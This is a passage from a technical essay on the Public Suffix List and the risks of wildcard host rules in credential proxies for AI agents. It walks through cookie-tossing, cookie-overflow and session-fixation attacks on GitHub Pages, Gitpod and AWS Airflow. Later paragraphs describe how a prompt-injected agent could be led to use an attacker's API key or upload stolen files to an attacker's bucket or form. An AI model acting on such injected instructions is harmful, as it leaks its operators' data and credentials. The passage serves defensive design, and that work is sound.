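McQuistin and colleagues tried to measure how many programs carry old copies of the list and how much difference those copies make. They searched GitHub for public projects containing a file named `public_suffix_list.dat`, found 273, and read each one to see how it used the file.

Of the 273 projects, 68 had a fixed copy of the list and no way to update it. In 43 of those, the copy was part of the working program, and in nearly all the rest it was only for testing. Another 35 projects tried to fetch a new copy, either when a developer built the program or when the program started. The remaining 170 got the list through a library, most often the one that comes with Java. The researchers did not check whether those libraries were up to date, so it is unknown whether the projects in this largest group had a current list.

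The fixed copies had a median age of 825 days on 8 December 2022. The built-in copies in the 35 projects that update the list were older, with a median of 915 days. Those copies matter only if the download fails, but some programs then use the old copy without reporting an error. A credential proxy is particularly at risk because it may well run on a network that blocks most outgoing connections, including the one that would fetch the list.

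To estimate the effect, the researchers took the host names from 498 million web requests, recorded in July 2022 by the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls popular websites. They sorted these names into registrable domains with each of the 1,142 versions of the list published up to October 2022. They then counted how many names ended up in a different group from the one the newest version gave. The results for five of the projects with fixed copies give a good idea of the pattern:

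| Project | What it is | Age of its list in days | Host names affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| python-fido2 | library for security keys | 188 | 1 |
| SapMachine | SAP's version of Java | 376 | 3,966 |
| Autopsy | digital forensics tool | 746 | 21,494 |
| Bitwarden server | password manager | 1,596 | 36,326 |
| TSpider | web crawler | 2,070 | 49,581 |

McQuistin and colleagues count 1,313 missing suffixes and 50,750 affected host names across projects with fixed copies of the list in working code. They count a suffix as missing if even one project lacked it, so the oldest copies account for most of both totals. TSpider's copy alone affects nearly all of those host names, and that project had 68 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). The median project had 60 stars, and they report no cases of data loss. Their study also missed closed-source programs and projects that gave the file another name.

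I would not, then, read 50,750 as a measure of harm done.

For individual projects, a copy about six months old made almost no difference in this sample, while copies two years old put more than 20,000 names in the wrong group. Many of those names were on shared parent domains where strangers can publish what they like. For example, 23 of the 43 projects lacked the entry for myshopify.com, where Shopify puts its customers' stores, and 27 lacked digitaloceanspaces.com, where DigitalOcean's cloud customers store files.

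Bitwarden is the closest of these programs to a credential proxy, since a password manager also holds secrets and must match them to the right sites. With an outdated list, it could offer to fill in a password saved for one customer's site on a different customer's site. The user can see the page and decline, but a credential proxy adds the key without asking, so the same mistake would send the secret immediately.

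### What the maintainers warn against

The volunteers object to several uses of the list. Some programs use it to decide whether a domain name is valid, which the Public Suffix List website calls dangerous. Top-level domains come and go, and a program with an old copy will reject new ones that work. The project recommends querying the DNS instead. Its submissions page also states that the list is "not intended to be any indication of security or trust", and the guidelines repeat several times that it is just a list.

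These warnings are about treating an entry in the list as an endorsement, or an old copy as a current one. They don't rule out using the list to protect API keys. A proxy that blocks keys from being sent across a public suffix uses the list only to withhold trust that a wildcard rule would otherwise have given.

The project's website describes a very similar use and contains no objection to it. Some network firewalls check the wildcard patterns in their allowlists against the list, so that an administrator can allow `*.github.com`, where GitHub controls every name, but not `*.github.io`, where its users control the names. A credential proxy could check its host rules the same way.

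### The attempt to replace it

The IETF set up a working group called DBOUND, short for "domain boundaries", to find something better than a central file. According to its charter, programs use the list to determine which parent domain can set policy for a name and whether two names are under the same administrative control. A credential proxy needs to make the second check on a host and a wildcard base.

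The group closed in April 2017. *Domain Boundaries (DBOUND)*, a 2023 request by Woolf, Pearce and Wicinski for a new meeting, says that the group never agreed on a problem statement. A draft written for the restart, also kept by the IETF, attributes the failure to goals that were too ambitious. The first group had tried to serve cookies, email, certificates and several other uses at once. At the new meeting in March 2023, according to the minutes, *dbound2* (2023), participants put off forming a group until somebody had drafted a charter and some solutions.

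### How DMARC stopped using the list

DMARC is an email system that lets a domain's owner tell mail servers what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. A mail server has to determine whether the domain in the "From" line and the domain that authenticated the message belong to the same organisation. For example, if news.example.com is in the "From" line and foo.example.com authenticated the message, the server should normally accept the pair.

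The original version of DMARC used a public suffix list to find the organisational domain, which is much the same as the registrable domain. It did not specify which list to use or how often to update it, so two mail servers could reach different results for the same message. On 20 May 2026 the IETF published a new version, RFC 9989, and *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) mentions the replacement of the list first among the changes.

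Mail servers now use a procedure called a DNS tree walk. Starting from a.mail.example.com, the server looks for a DMARC record at that name, then at mail.example.com, example.com and com. A record can carry a `psd` tag ("public suffix domain") that states where a boundary lies. The IETF's standard has the server choose the organisational domain from the records it finds, working from the longest name to the shortest:

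1. If a record has `psd=n`, its domain is the organisational domain.
2. If a record above the starting point has `psd=y`, its domain is a public suffix, and the organisational domain is one label below it.
3. If neither tag settles the matter, the organisational domain is the shortest name that has a record.
4. If there are no records at all, it is the name where the walk began.

For example, if the only record is at com and has `psd=y`, the organisational domain of a.mail.example.com is example.com. The standard also limits each walk to eight queries, because an attacker could otherwise send mail from names with hundreds of labels and keep the server busy. For a name with 13 labels, the server queries the full name and then skips to the last seven labels.

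The main advantage is that domain owners publish the boundary themselves and can change it without waiting for a volunteer or a software update. But an early draft charter for the IETF's Domain Boundaries (DBOUND) working group had called an upward tree walk "unacceptable" because the DNS contains no information about administrative boundaries and a common ancestor proves nothing. The `psd` tag adds the missing information, but the objection still applies where nobody has set the tag, because the server then falls back on the shortest name with a record, which is a common ancestor.

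Suppose pages.example gives subdomains to customers and has published a DMARC record for its own mail, without `psd=y`. If there are no other records, walks from alice.pages.example and bob.pages.example both end at pages.example, so the server treats Alice and Bob as one organisation. Alice can prevent this for her own mail by publishing a record with `psd=n`.

A credential proxy that borrowed the tree walk could not rely on the same remedy. If an operator allowlisted `*.pages.example` and Bob wanted the key, he would have no reason to publish a record that marked his host as separate. The proxy would depend on pages.example to set `psd=y`, and a hosting company whose customers send no email from their subdomains has little reason to do so. The proxy would also need a policy for failed lookups. RFC 9989 lets a mail server deliver a message when the DNS does not answer, but a proxy that sent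 a key then could not get it back.

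## GitHub Pages in 2013: cookies planted from a sibling site

GitHub, the code-hosting company, hosts its users' websites on GitHub Pages. Until April 2013 those sites had addresses such as alice.github.com, directly under the domain where users log in to GitHub. GitHub's post *Yummy cookies across domains*, published on 9 April 2013, explains that the company had moved them all to github.io the Friday before to make phishing harder and to stop Pages sites from planting cookies on github.com.

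The public suffix list could not prevent the cookies from being planted because github.com was an ordinary registrable domain. Browsers therefore treated GitHub and all its Pages users as one party.

### A second cookie with the same name

GitHub made its session cookie, `_session`, host-only, so most browsers sent it to github.com and never to alice.github.com. Internet Explorer also sent host-only cookies to subdomains, as Bortz, Barth and Czeskis noted in *Origin Cookies* (2011), a paper on protecting web sessions. Even then, a Pages user could not read the cookie, because GitHub ran the servers, users only uploaded files, and the cookie's `HttpOnly` attribute hid it from scripts.

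But a script on alice.github.com could set a cookie of its own, also named `_session`, with `Domain=.github.com`. A browser replaces a stored cookie only if the new one has the same name, domain and path. These two had different domains, so the browser kept both. When the user next visited github.com, the request contained something like this:

`Cookie: _session=PLANTED; _session=GENUINE`

The Cookie header has only names and values, so GitHub's server could not determine which cookie its own site had set. Rack, the Ruby library that read the header, used the first one. Security researchers call this attack cookie tossing.

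GitHub had long planned to move the Pages sites, and it sped up the move after a researcher, Egor Homakov, published a working attack of this kind. The move took a few weeks, and in the meantime GitHub tried to block planted cookies on its own servers.

### What GitHub tried on its servers

GitHub's engineers started with requests that contained two `_session` cookies, since somebody must have planted one of them. The server didn't have to identify which one. It redirected the browser to the same page with an instruction to delete the `_session` cookie set for .github.com. This didn't affect the genuine host-only cookie, so the browser's second request contained only that one, and the user noticed nothing.

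An attacker could get around this by giving the planted cookie a path, such as `/notifications`. A browser deletes a cookie only if the instruction matches the cookie's name, domain and path, and GitHub's instruction specified the root path, `/`. The planted cookie therefore survived, so the server kept finding the duplicate and redirecting, and the browser was stuck in a loop.

The path helps the attacker in another way. *Cookie Crumbles* (Squarcina, Adão and colleagues, 2023) tested the order in which browsers send duplicate cookies, which GitHub had believed could be arbitrary. Browsers that follow the standard send the cookie with the most specific path first, and most servers use the first cookie they find. An attacker can therefore usually make the server use the planted cookie by giving it a deeper path than the genuine one.

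The server could not look up a planted cookie's path, so GitHub had it send a separate deletion for every path that might apply. For a visit to `/libgit2/libgit2/pull/1457`, it sent five, starting with `/` and adding the next part of the path each time. GitHub called this inelegant but found it worked surprisingly well.

An attacker could next disguise the cookie's name. In web addresses, `%73` is another way of writing "s", and Rack decoded cookie names as if they were parts of an address, so it read `_%73ession` as `_session`. The browser stored the cookie under the disguised name, so an instruction to delete `_session` did not remove it. GitHub had to bypass Rack's decoding, search the raw names for any that decoded to `_session`, and delete each one under the name the browser used.

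GitHub had no answer to the last attack, cookie overflow. Browsers limit how many cookies they keep for a domain and its subdomains together. In 2013 the limit was 150 in Firefox and 180 in Chrome. In Chrome, the attack went like this:

1. A script on a Pages site sets 180 junk cookies for .github.com. Chrome keeps the newest 180, so the genuine session cookie disappears.
2. The script sets the expiry date of all the junk cookies to a date in the past, and Chrome deletes them.
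3. The script plants its own `_session` cookie.

The next request to github.com contains only one `_session` cookie, so the server has no duplicate to find. Even if the server could recognise the value as false, the attacker would still have logged the user out.

Firefox resisted the attack at the time because it stored a subdomain's cookies separately from the parent's. That difference seems to have disappeared. Squarcina, Adão and colleagues found that recent versions of both browsers kept 180 cookies per site and discarded the oldest first, which left both open to overflow. Safari had no limit, so the attack failed there.

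Moving the Pages sites to github.io ended all these attacks on GitHub, because a browser won't let alice.github.io set a cookie for github.com. The entry for github.io in the public suffix list protects Pages users from one another.

### How much harm a planted cookie can do

GitHub called hosting users' content under a subdomain "simply a security suicide", but rated the attacks as not critical. It believed an attacker could not take over anyone's session, and could do little beyond phishing and annoying people by logging them out. One reason was that at every login GitHub replaced its anti-forgery tokens, which are secret values that a site puts in its own forms so it can reject forms submitted by other sites.

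That was a fair judgement of GitHub's own site, but other sites have fared much worse. Bortz and colleagues had already described the general danger. An attacker logs in to a shop, copies their own session cookie and plants it in a victim's browser. Unknowingly using the attacker's account, the victim types in a credit card number, which the shop saves where the attacker can read it. The shop can't prevent this by choosing an unguessable cookie name, because the attacker can first push the real cookie out by overflow.

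Snyk's *Hijacking OAUTH flows via Cookie Tossing* describes a 2024 case involving Gitpod, which rents out online programming environments and ran each customer's environment on a subdomain of gitpod.io. Researchers at Snyk, a security company, put a script in their own environment that planted their own Gitpod session cookie in the browser of anyone who opened it. They limited the cookie to two paths that Gitpod used only when a customer connected an account at a code host such as Bitbucket.

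The victim stayed logged in as themselves everywhere else on Gitpod. But when the victim connected a Bitbucket account, the browser sent the planted cookie, and Gitpod attached the victim's repositories to the researchers' account. The researchers could then read the victim's code and push changes to it. Snyk reported the flaw on 26 June 2024, and Gitpod fixed it on 1 July.

Anti-forgery tokens are a weaker defence than GitHub's experience suggests, because many sites don't replace them at login. Squarcina, Adão and colleagues examined 13 popular web frameworks, the toolkits that programmers use to build sites, and found flaws in nine that let a planted cookie compromise a session. In slides for a conference talk of the same name, Squarcina and Adão work through an attack on a site built with Flask, a Python framework, and two common add-ons:

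1. The attacker opens the site's login page without logging in, and receives a session cookie and a matching anti-forgery token.
2. The attacker plants that cookie in the victim's browser.
3. The victim logs in. The site marks the session as the victim's but keeps the secret from which it calculates tokens.
4. The attacker's token is therefore still valid. A page on the attacker's subdomain can use it to submit forms in the victim's name.

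### How strangers get a subdomain

Two years before GitHub moved its Pages sites, Bortz and colleagues introduced the term "related-domain attacker" for somebody who controls a website on a subdomain of the target's registrable domain, or on its parent. They warned that hosting companies were creating thousands of these attackers. Heroku, for example, ran customers' programs at names like app1.heroku.com and its own payment pages at payments.heroku.com, so any customer could plant cookies on other customers' sites and on the payment pages.

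A company that doesn't rent out subdomains can still lose control of one through a subdomain takeover. Suppose it points shop.example.com at a hosting service, then later closes its account there but forgets to delete the DNS record. If the service lets any customer claim a name that already points to it, a stranger can open an account, claim shop.example.com and publish whatever they like there.

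In *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2021), Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues measured how common the problem was. They used public records to find 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular domains, then looked for those that pointed to an expired domain anybody could buy or to an unclaimed account at a hosting service. They tested each service's rules using their own accounts and domain, and did not take over any real site.

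The researchers found 1,520 subdomains that a stranger could have claimed, spread over 887 sites, including cnn.com, harvard.edu and cisco.com. Those sites were fewer than 2% of the sites studied, but the risk rose steeply with the number of subdomains. About 15% of domains with more than 50,000 subdomains had at least one open to takeover. The true total may be much higher, because another 13,532 names pointed to cloud servers that appeared to be switched off. The researchers left these names out of their later tests because confirming the risk would have required renting servers.

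They also collected 24,924 probable session cookies from the affected sites and worked out what an attacker with one of the open subdomains could do to each. The attacker could have stolen 14% of them and planted a rival to 99%. The gap is so wide because host-only scope prevents theft but not planting, exactly as at GitHub. (The sample included only sites that already had an open subdomain, so the 99% does not describe the web as a whole.)

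The researchers notified the owners, mostly through Austria's national computer emergency team. Six months later, the researchers rechecked 1,362 of the subdomains and found that the owners had fixed only 15%.

They also tested 31 hosting and dynamic DNS services, and found that 20 of them left customers' sites open to attack from other customers. The most extreme case was FreeDNS, which let its users create names under 52,443 domains, none of them on the public suffix list. The FreeDNS maintainer acknowledged the flaw but took no action, because keeping thousands of entries up to date by hand would be impossible.

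### Binding a cookie to one host

Bortz and colleagues proposed a new kind of cookie that only the exact origin (the combination of protocol, host and port) could set or receive. The browser would send it in a separate header, `Origin-Cookie`, so a server could tell it from an ordinary cookie. They added this to Chrome with a 573-line patch.

Browsers eventually adopted a simpler version that needs no new header, the `__Host-` prefix for secure, host-only cookies. The prefix puts the missing information in the cookie's name, which the server can always read. A script on alice.github.com could not plant `__Host-session` on github.com, because it would need to set a Domain attribute, and browsers reject `__Host-` cookies that have one. Browsers also require the cookie's path to be `/`, so an attacker can't gain priority with a deeper path. Gitpod used this prefix for its fix.

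It doesn't stop overflow from deleting the genuine cookie, but the attacker can't replace that cookie with a false one, so the user is only logged out.

The guarantee holds only if the browser and server read cookie names the same way, and at first they didn't. The standard allowed cookies with no name, which browsers sent as a bare value. Squarcina, Adão and colleagues set a nameless cookie whose value was `__Host-sid=evil`, and it reached the server looking like a cookie named `__Host-sid`. Chrome fixed this in version 104 and Firefox in version 105. PHP, the language behind most websites, had a similar flaw. It turned dots in cookie names into underscores, so `..Host-sid` became `__Host-sid`. Its developers have fixed that too.

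Very few sites use the `__Host-` prefix. Squarcina, Adão and colleagues found it on 77 of the 100,000 most popular sites in July 2021 and on 133 in June 2022. Beugin (2025), in the *Web Almanac* chapter on cookies, examined the HTTP Archive's July 2025 crawl and called adoption of cookie prefixes "almost non-existent". Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, found the prefix on 802 of the 314,878 sites that set a cookie on 13 June 2026, about a quarter of one percent. Helme's crawler visits only home pages, so it misses sites that set the cookie at login, but these probably wouldn't raise the share much.

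Part of the reason is probably that many companies want one login to work on several subdomains, which a `__Host-` cookie doesn't allow. Renaming a cookie also logs out everyone who has the old one, unless the site accepts both for a while.

Browser makers are still adding cookie prefixes. A malicious script running on the right host can set a `__Host-` cookie, so Weiss (2025) announced another prefix for Chrome in *Intent to Implement and Ship*: `__Http-`, for cookies that only a server's response can set. A combined form reached Firefox 142, according to the Firefox bug tracker entry *Rename the __HostHttp- cookie prefix to __Host-Http-*.

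### Host rules and names in other hands

In March 2013, a credential proxy rule that allowed a GitHub key to be sent to `*.github.com` would have covered every Pages site as well as GitHub's own servers. The key would probably have been safe, but only because GitHub gave Pages users no way to read incoming requests. At Heroku, where customers ran their own programs, the equivalent rule would have let any customer collect the key.

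Checking the wildcard's base domain against the public suffix list would not have caught the GitHub rule, because github.com was not a public suffix. The check would also miss a subdomain takeover today. If a stranger claims shop.example.com, that name still shares a registrable domain with api.example.com, and `*.example.com` covers both.

Content Security Policy, which tells browsers the hosts from which a page may load scripts and other content, has a similar wildcard rule and accepts entries such as `*.bar.com`. Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues found 428 hosts with policies that would have stopped an ordinary attacker but that trusted at least one related domain. An attacker with one of the open subdomains could have bypassed the policies on 139 of those hosts, about a third.

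An exact host rule avoids nearly all of this. Only one host could read GitHub's session cookie, so nobody on a Pages site could. An exact rule protects an API key in the same way, and it is more flexible than a host-only cookie. A website that needs a cookie on two hosts has to share it with the whole domain, but an operator can list api.example.com and uploads.example.com separately. The exact rule can still fail if the service retires api.example.com and a stranger claims that name, but the operator has only one name to watch. A wildcard rule for a typical site in the 2021 study would have covered about 500.

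The planting attacks mostly don't apply to a credential proxy, because its keys come from the operator, not from the hosts it contacts. Similarly, Snyk says cookie tossing does not work on websites that carry the session in an `Authorization` header, which is also where many services expect an API key.

The agent itself can still cause the same kind of harm. An attacker who injects instructions into it could make it use the attacker's API key instead of the placeholder. The request would go to the approved host, and a proxy that only swaps placeholders would forward it unchanged. Any files the agent uploaded would land in the attacker's account, much as the credit card number did in the shop. Even an exact host rule cannot prevent this, because the request goes to the right host. The proxy would have to remove or overwrite any credential the agent supplies.

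## Amazon's shared domains and the 2024 Airflow takeover

GitHub solved its cookie problem by moving its users' sites to another domain. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would find that much harder because its own services share amazonaws.com with many customers' files and programs, and a lot of software has addresses under that domain written into it. Amazon instead asks the public suffix list to include the parts of amazonaws.com that customers share. In 2023 a researcher found that Amazon had missed some, and that one customer could use the missing entries to take over another customer's account on an AWS service.

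The service runs Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. Each customer manages jobs through a web panel whose address was under amazonaws.com. *FlowFixation* (2024), a report from the researcher's employer, the security company Tenable, describes the attack.

### How the takeover worked

The panel gave a session cookie to anyone who requested one. The cookie was useless until a customer logged in through the AWS website. The panel then marked that session as the customer's, but mistakenly kept the same session identifier. A site should issue a new identifier at login so that nobody who saw the old one can use it.

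In outline, the attack had four steps:

1. The attacker requests a session from the victim's panel, without logging in, and notes the identifier.
2. The victim opens a link to the attacker's page, which also has an address under amazonaws.com. A script there sets a cookie containing that identifier for all of amazonaws.com.
3. The page redirects the victim to the panel's login. If the victim is already signed in to AWS, the login finishes by itself, using the planted cookie.
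4. The attacker now has the identifier of a logged-in session and can use it from their own computer.

This is session fixation by cookie tossing. The attacker gave the planted cookie a deeper path so that it would take priority, as in the attacks on GitHub. The third step was optional because the attacker could instead wait for the victim's next login.

Inside the panel, the attacker could start jobs and read connection strings, which tell Airflow how to reach databases and often contain passwords. In some cases, the attacker could also run code on the underlying machine.

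Amazon told Dark Reading, for *Session Takeover Bug in AWS Apache Airflow Reveals Larger Cloud Risk*, that it had released a fix in September 2023, six months before Tenable published, and that the attack was complex and required social engineering. That description is partly fair because the attacker had to know the address of the victim's panel, but the social engineering was just getting someone to click one link.

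### Why the first attempt failed

Liv Matan, the Tenable researcher, first tried to plant the cookie from S3, Amazon's file storage service. An S3 customer keeps files in a "bucket" with a name such as alice.s3.amazonaws.com, and the files can include web pages with scripts. Matan put a page in a bucket, and its script tried to set a cookie for amazonaws.com, but the browser ignored it because the names of S3 buckets were on the public suffix list.

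Matan then searched Google for other services with amazonaws.com addresses and found API Gateway, which gives a customer's program a public address and passes requests on to it. Its names were not on the list, so a script at an API Gateway address was able to set the same cookie.

The parent domain, amazonaws.com, was not on the list in either case, so the failure at S3 is a little surprising. Under the current cookie draft, browsers should reject a cookie if its domain is a public suffix. Since amazonaws.com isn't one, a browser that followed the draft exactly would have accepted the cookie from the bucket.

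Chrome and Firefox are stricter and, in effect, require the host and the cookie's domain to have the same registrable domain. With `s3.amazonaws.com` on the list, the registrable domain of alice.s3.amazonaws.com is that whole name, not amazonaws.com. Matan's API Gateway host matched only the entry for `com`, so its registrable domain was amazonaws.com, the same as the cookie's.

### Listed names under an unlisted parent

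An August 2025 copy of the list that Mozilla publishes has hundreds of entries ending in amazonaws.com, but still none for amazonaws.com itself. The results for individual hosts are uneven:

| Host | Who controls it | Longest matching entry | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| sqs.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com | Amazon | `com` | amazonaws.com |
| sqs.us-east-1.amazonaws.com | Amazon | `us-east-1.amazonaws.com` | the whole name |
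| alice.s3.amazonaws.com | a customer | `s3.amazonaws.com` | the whole name |
| abc.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com | a customer | `execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com` | the whole name |

The first two hosts belong to the same Amazon message service in two regions (groups of data centres in one area). They get different results because the list has an entry for all of one region, us-east-1. That entry goes back to *Add AWS EC2 to PSL*, a request by weppos to cover Amazon's server rental service, EC2.

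Suppose a credential proxy tries to prevent overly broad wildcards by refusing any whose base domain is a public suffix. It would refuse `*.github.io`, the Public Suffix List website's example of a bad firewall rule. But it would accept `*.amazonaws.com`, because amazonaws.com is an ordinary registrable domain, not a public suffix. The rule would cover every bucket and API Gateway address.

Such a check can lead an operator to write a more dangerous rule. It refuses `*.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com`, which covers one service in one region, because that base is on the public suffix list. If the operator then shortens the base to `amazonaws.com`, the proxy accepts the rule.

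Wildcard entries in the list cause a similar problem. The entry `*.elb.amazonaws.com` covers the addresses of customers' load balancers. Like kawasaki.jp, elb.amazonaws.com is not itself a public suffix on a strict reading of its entry, and Go's public suffix library follows that reading. A proxy that used this library to check only the base of a host rule would therefore accept `*.elb.amazonaws.com`, although the names under it belong to many different customers.

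Adding amazonaws.com to the list would fix the check on `*.amazonaws.com`, but it would not separate customers. If it were the only entry, the registrable domain of abc.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com would be eu-central-1.amazonaws.com, which every API Gateway customer in that region shares, so the list needs the longer entries either way. A proxy can handle amazonaws.com while it is unlisted by comparing the registrable domains of the host and the wildcard base, much as browsers do for cookies.

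Some Amazon hosts have no registrable domain to compare. A bug report on Go's *x/net/publicsuffix* gives two examples, the server ec2-34-205-106-31.compute-1.amazonaws.com and the website host s3-website-us-east-1.amazonaws.com. Each is a public suffix with no further label in front of it, so the library returns an error. A proxy that ignored this error and compared the ends of the names instead would send a key to a host that the list is meant to keep separate.

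### Gaps at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Matan then looked for other cloud services whose customers shared an unlisted domain. The search was not exhaustive, and Tenable expected there to be more such services.

| Company | Missing names that Tenable found | Response | On the list in August 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | sagemaker.aws, amplifyapp.com, airflow.amazonaws.com, and execute-api names in each region | Added names for these services and several others | Yes, mostly through separate entries for each region |
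| Microsoft | azure-api.net, azureedge.net, azurefd.net, blob.core.windows.net, cloudapp.azure.com, cloudapp.net, servicebus.windows.net, trafficmanager.net | Agreed to add all eight | All except cloudapp.azure.com |
| Google | googleusercontent.com | Declined | No |

Google replied that it did not consider the issue "severe enough" to track as a security bug. For cookies, that position can reasonably be defended, because a planted cookie usually does serious harm only if the target site has a second flaw, such as Airflow's unchanging session identifier, and a company can fix that flaw directly. Tenable called session fixation the main cause of the Airflow takeover and the public suffix list a second layer of defence.

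The argument doesn't work for API keys, because an attacker needs no second flaw to steal one. If a host rule covers the attacker's server, the proxy sends the key there. Servers rented from Google get names under googleusercontent.com by default. A host rule of `*.googleusercontent.com` would cover all of them, and no check based on the list would reject it, because the servers and the wildcard base have the same registrable domain.

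The public suffix list does include googleapis.com, where Google hosts many of its own APIs. A proxy that follows the list will therefore refuse `*.googleapis.com`, a rule that an operator with a Google API key might well write. The operator can instead list the full hostname of each API they need.

The Microsoft case shows how easy it is to get an entry wrong. *Azure updates for Microsoft Corporate Domains* (edwa001, 2023), the company's request of 8 November 2023, included a plain entry for `cloudapp.azure.com`. But customers get names that include a region, such as `alice.westeurope.cloudapp.azure.com`. Under the plain entry, that host's registrable domain would have been `westeurope.cloudapp.azure.com`, which all customers in the region share.

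Somebody noticed this during the review, and Microsoft changed the entry to `*.cloudapp.azure.com`. Microsoft had also first put the DNS records that prove control of the domains in the wrong place, so the volunteers had to wait for those. They accepted the request on 2 February 2024, but by August 2025 the entry for cloudapp.azure.com had disappeared from the list. Without it, alice.westeurope.cloudapp.azure.com and every other customer's server share the registrable domain azure.com.

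So a proxy that compares registrable domains can make a safe decision one year and an unsafe one the next, even if it always has the newest list.

### New regions

Amazon needs separate entries in the public suffix list for each region because it puts the region in the middle of the domain name, and an asterisk in the list can stand only for the leftmost label. Whenever Amazon opens a region, someone has to submit new entries for each service that customers share. Tenable found that the list initially lacked the Israeli region.

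Amazon now sends the volunteers regular batches of changes. The batch they accepted on 12 July 2024, almost four months after Tenable published its report, added Airflow names in nine more regions, including Israel. Explaining the batch in *AWS Submissions to the Public Suffix List*, aph3rson (2024) writes that Amazon's security staff and service teams had identified services where different customers share a suffix.

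The August 2025 copy still had gaps of this kind. It listed API Gateway names in 32 regions under amazonaws.com, but it had no API Gateway or S3 entries for ap-southeast-7 (Thailand) or mx-central-1 (Mexico). Amazon's login service, Cognito, had entries for both, so Amazon had evidently begun to add the new regions, but not for every service.

For an API Gateway host in Mexico, the longest match in that copy is `com`, which makes amazonaws.com its registrable domain. Matan used the same gap in 2023. The gap would also defeat a proxy that compared the registrable domains of the host and the wildcard base. If the operator had written `*.amazonaws.com`, the proxy would refuse to send a key to an attacker's API Gateway host in Frankfurt but would send it to one in Mexico, and the attacker can choose the region.

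Amazon may have closed these gaps since. *Updated* (Inglis, 2026), which announces a new packaged copy of the list, includes further batches from Amazon for the third and fourth quarters of 2025. But Amazon will add more regions, and each one can be unprotected until Amazon submits its names and the proxy receives the updated list.

### Wildcards in agents' allowlists

Operators write rules like `*.amazonaws.com` for AI agents. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?*, a guide published by the AI security company PromptArmor on 13 May 2026, lists it among the patterns the company frequently sees, along with `*.blob.core.windows.net` and `*.cloudapp.azure.com`. The developer usually wants the agent to reach one bucket or server, but any customer of the same cloud, including an attacker, can get a name that the wildcard covers. PromptArmor advises operators to approve the exact host instead.

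Microsoft gives firewall administrators the opposite advice, telling them to use wildcards such as `*.blob.core.windows.net` because its services have millions of names and keep adding more. This makes sense for an office network whose users may need storage belonging to many companies. An agent that needs one storage account doesn't need a wildcard, because its operator knows the account's name.

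PromptArmor writes about network allowlists, where an attacker only needs a name that the wildcard covers. A prompt-injected agent can upload stolen files to the attacker's bucket, where the attacker can open them.

A host rule for an API key is different, because the proxy normally puts the key in a request header. To steal it, the attacker needs a host where they can read the headers of incoming requests.

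| Wildcard rule | How an attacker gets a name | Can the attacker read the headers? |
|---|---|---|
| `*.s3.amazonaws.com` | Creates a bucket | Normally no, because Amazon's servers handle the request |
| `*.blob.core.windows.net` | Opens a storage account | Normally no, because Microsoft's servers handle the request |
| `*.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com` | Creates an API | Yes, by forwarding requests to their own server |
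| `*.cloudapp.azure.com` | Rents a server | Yes, because they run the server |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Any of the Amazon methods | Yes, through API Gateway or a rented server |

The owner of an S3 bucket can see the stored files and turn on a request log, but the log leaves out the `Authorization` header. GitHub Pages gave the same protection in 2013. The S3 log does record the full address of each request, so it would include a key that a proxy put in the address.

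API Gateway gives no such protection. In Matan's attack, it received the victim's request at an amazonaws.com address and forwarded it to a server that Matan ran outside Amazon, which served the attack page. Suppose a company has an internal ordering system behind API Gateway, and its agent's proxy adds an access token to requests for `*.amazonaws.com`. An attacker can create their own API and get the agent to send it one request. API Gateway then forwards that request to the attacker's server, and can include the token. Adding the token only to HTTPS requests would not prevent this, because API Gateway addresses use HTTPS too.

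The danger is smaller for keys to Amazon's own services. Programs normally sign each request with the secret key instead of sending it, so an attacker who receives a request gets a signature but not the secret key. Tokens for customers' own systems lack this protection unless the customer builds it.

I would be wary of allowing a wildcard for a storage service on the grounds that customers can't read request headers there, because the provider can add a feature that shows customers more of each request without telling operators who rely on the old behaviour. That reasoning also doesn't justify allowing `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers so many services that one of them is bound to let a customer read headers.

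Allowing only exact host names also doesn't separate customers who share a single host. PromptArmor gives the example of docs.google.com, which an operator might approve so that an agent can read the company's documents. An attacker can create a Google Form on the same host and get the agent to submit stolen data to it. The form's owner receives the answers but not the request headers, so an API key that the proxy adds to a header would still go only to Google.

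## Matching errors in cookie libraries

Scripts, servers and command-line tools also handle cookies, usually through a library that decides, as a browser would, where each cookie may go. Programmers have got this wrong even with a sound rule and a current copy of the public suffix list, because they compared host names carelessly. Credential proxies compare host names in much the same way, so their developers can easily repeat these mistakes.

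### Endings that ignore the dot

Python's standard library includes a cookie jar, which stores cookies from the servers a program contacts and adds them to later requests. Until 2019 it could send acme.com's cookies to badacme.com. Karthikeyan Singaravelan wrote the fix, which Deily (2019) published in *bpo-35121*.

The jar stores a domain cookie with a dot in front, as .acme.com, and a host-only cookie without one, as acme.com. Before each request, it put a dot in front of the destination host and checked whether the result ended with the stored domain. The fix adds the missing dot to the stored domain as well. For a host-only cookie from acme.com, the two tests give these results:

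| Destination, with the added dot | Old test: ends with `acme.com`? | New test: ends with `.acme.com`? |
|---|---|---|
| `.acme.com` | yes | yes |
| `.www.acme.com` | yes | yes |
| `.badacme.com` | yes | no |

Domain cookies were safe because their stored form already had the dot. The flaw exposed only host-only cookies, which should have had the narrowest scope. *CVE-2018-20852*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives the example of an attacker who uses pythonicexample.com to steal cookies for example.com. The attack requires the program to contact the attacker's server, which an agent that follows links will readily do. The flaw affected Python 2 up to version 2.7.16 and Python 3 until a series of fixes that included 3.7.3.

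The new test still lets www.acme.com receive a host-only cookie from acme.com, unless the programmer turns on a stricter option. A cookie meant for one host should be matched by checking that the two names are identical, which avoids boundary errors. A credential proxy should check exact host rules the same way, without using its wildcard code.

Even a correct dot test shows only that one name is below another. In the tests that came with the Python fix, for example, a cookie stored for com still passes the check at foo.bar.com.

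Artax, a PHP library for making web requests, apparently compared domain names from the start instead of the end. According to GitLab's *amphp/artax Cookie leakage to wrong origins and non-restricted cookie acceptance*, it sent cookies belonging to foo.bar.example.com to foo.bar, a separate domain under the top-level domain .bar. Artax also let any site set cookies for any other site. The developers changed it to accept a cookie only for the current domain or a parent domain, and never for a public suffix. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052* records a similar boundary error in how an AI coding agent's web-fetch tool checked trusted domains.

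### Spellings that curl missed

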